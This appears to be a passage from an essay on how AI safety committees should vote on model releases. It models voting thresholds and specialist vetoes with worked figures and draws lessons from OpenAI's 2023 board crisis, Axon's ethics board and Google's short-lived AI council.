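A venture investor can lose only the money she puts in and can gain many times as much, so she should accept many bad deals to avoid missing one great one. A release body's rare extreme outcome is a catastrophe, and waiting usually loses a few months of an ordinary product's value. A champion's rule for approvals would let through 67% of dangerous models in the earlier five-member example, because any one mistaken reviewer could release them.

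The reasoning about extremes does carry over in reverse. A dangerous model may be unremarkable in most respects but have one terrible flaw that only one specialist can see. Suppose five reviewers each cover a different risk, and a dangerous model has a flaw in only one of those areas. The specialist for that area approves it 20% of the time, as before. The other four see nothing wrong and each approve it 85% of the time, as they would a safe model.

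| Votes needed to approve | Dangerous models approved, all five can see the flaw | Dangerous models approved, one specialist can see it | Safe models halted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 5.8% | 91% | 2.7% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.7% | 60% | 16.5% |
| 5 of 5 | 0.03% | 10% | 55.6% |

When only one of five members knows that a model is dangerous, majority voting almost stops working because the other four approve the release. This is a serious problem for any body that picks members for their different expertise and then has them vote without much discussion. Letting one specialist block a release stops most of the dangerous models but also more than half of the safe ones.

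Such a block works better if specialists object only on clear evidence. Each might then catch 60% of the flaws in her own area and wrongly object to 2% of safe models. If one objection were enough to halt a release, the board would halt 9.6% of safe models and 63% of dangerous ones, which is better than four of five on both counts. Discussion could improve the results further. If a specialist has time before the vote to show her colleagues the flaw, the problem becomes the one in the first column again.

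### Five days at OpenAI

The best-known vote in the AI industry removed OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. The board had six members, including Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. The Verge Today (2026) reports that the other four, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and Ilya Sutskever, unanimously signed the decision on 16 November. They made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

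The directors were reluctant to explain why they had removed Altman. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a newsletter account, describes a meeting at which Murati and other executives threatened to quit unless the directors gave their reasons or resigned within 30 minutes. Nearly all the staff, including Murati and Sutskever, signed a letter threatening to leave. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, had offered the staff jobs. Altman returned five days after his removal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*.

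Some of the directors' reasons for removing Altman came out at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Toner testified that the directors were worried about a pattern of deceit and Altman's resistance to their oversight. Sutskever said he had been thinking about his concerns for around a year. A law firm that reviewed the events for a later board concluded in 2024 that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

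The dismissal was reversed because the company could not run without its staff, who could get jobs elsewhere. Employees also stood to make money from a share sale that the crisis had put in doubt. The voting threshold does not explain the reversal. The four directors who voted for the dismissal were a bare majority of the six-member board, so requiring five votes would have prevented it, but their authority was clear once they had made the decision. Three of the four soon left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and OpenAI later put him on the safety committee that can delay its releases.

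Employees would probably resist a vote to delay a model less than a vote to remove their leader, since a delay would set them back only a few weeks, but they would still have to carry it out. The directors weakened their position by staying silent, and a safety committee could make its case more easily if it could point to a test result. If some of the evidence about a dangerous model were too sensitive to publish, the committee would need at least a trusted group of staff who had seen it.

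### Axon's drones and Google's council

Companies can more easily override boards that only advise them. In 2022, the ethics board of Axon, which makes Tasers, voted 8 to 4 against a limited trial of Taser-equipped drones for police. A few weeks later, after the school shooting in Uvalde, Texas, the company announced Taser-equipped drones for schools despite the vote. Nine members then resigned, and Axon paused the project within days.

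The vote had failed, but the resignations worked because they publicly embarrassed Axon. But members can resign only once, and those who leave no longer see what the company plans. Axon later set up a new council, which Schuett and colleagues say gives feedback on a limited number of products.

Google announced an external council on AI in March 2019 and shut it down about a week later, before it had voted on anything. Thousands of employees had signed a petition against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender people and immigration, and another member had withdrawn. Staff pressure removed a body that was meant to restrain the company. Employees can also support caution, but a board can't count on them to do so.

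### Votes that others can undo

Pressure after the vote can matter more than the number of votes required. For the five-member body with independent members, if management or investors get one in four refusals overturned, whether or not the model is safe, the share of dangerous models that reach the public under a simple majority rises from 5.8% to 29%. Requiring four votes to approve a release lowers that share to 26%. Keeping the simple majority but halving the number of overturned refusals lowers it to 18%.

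A refusal is also easier to reverse than an approval, at least for open weights. Supporters of a release need to win only one vote, so a refusal lasts only if it survives every later challenge. If a refusal had a 10% chance of being reversed each month, 72% of refusals would be reversed within a year. A charter can make reversals less frequent by allowing a new vote only when the developer brings new evidence or a changed model. It can also require as many votes to withdraw a refusal as to approve a release, so that a majority tired of repeated votes can't simply let the model through.

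Rules like these bind a company only if an outsider can enforce them. Axon's board had no outside enforcement, while OpenAI's safety committee has some through the terms the company agreed with Delaware's attorney general. OpenAI's old board had full legal authority but still lost, so enforceable powers are not enough if the people who must carry out a decision refuse.

Publishing the vote is easier, and evidence from China suggests that it gives dissenting members influence even when they lose. A single director's dissent there moved share prices and brought in the regulator without blocking the proposal. A release committee could do the equivalent by sending any dissent, with its reasons, to a regulator within a day or so. Management could still overrule the dissenter, but it would know that someone with the power to investigate had read her reasons.
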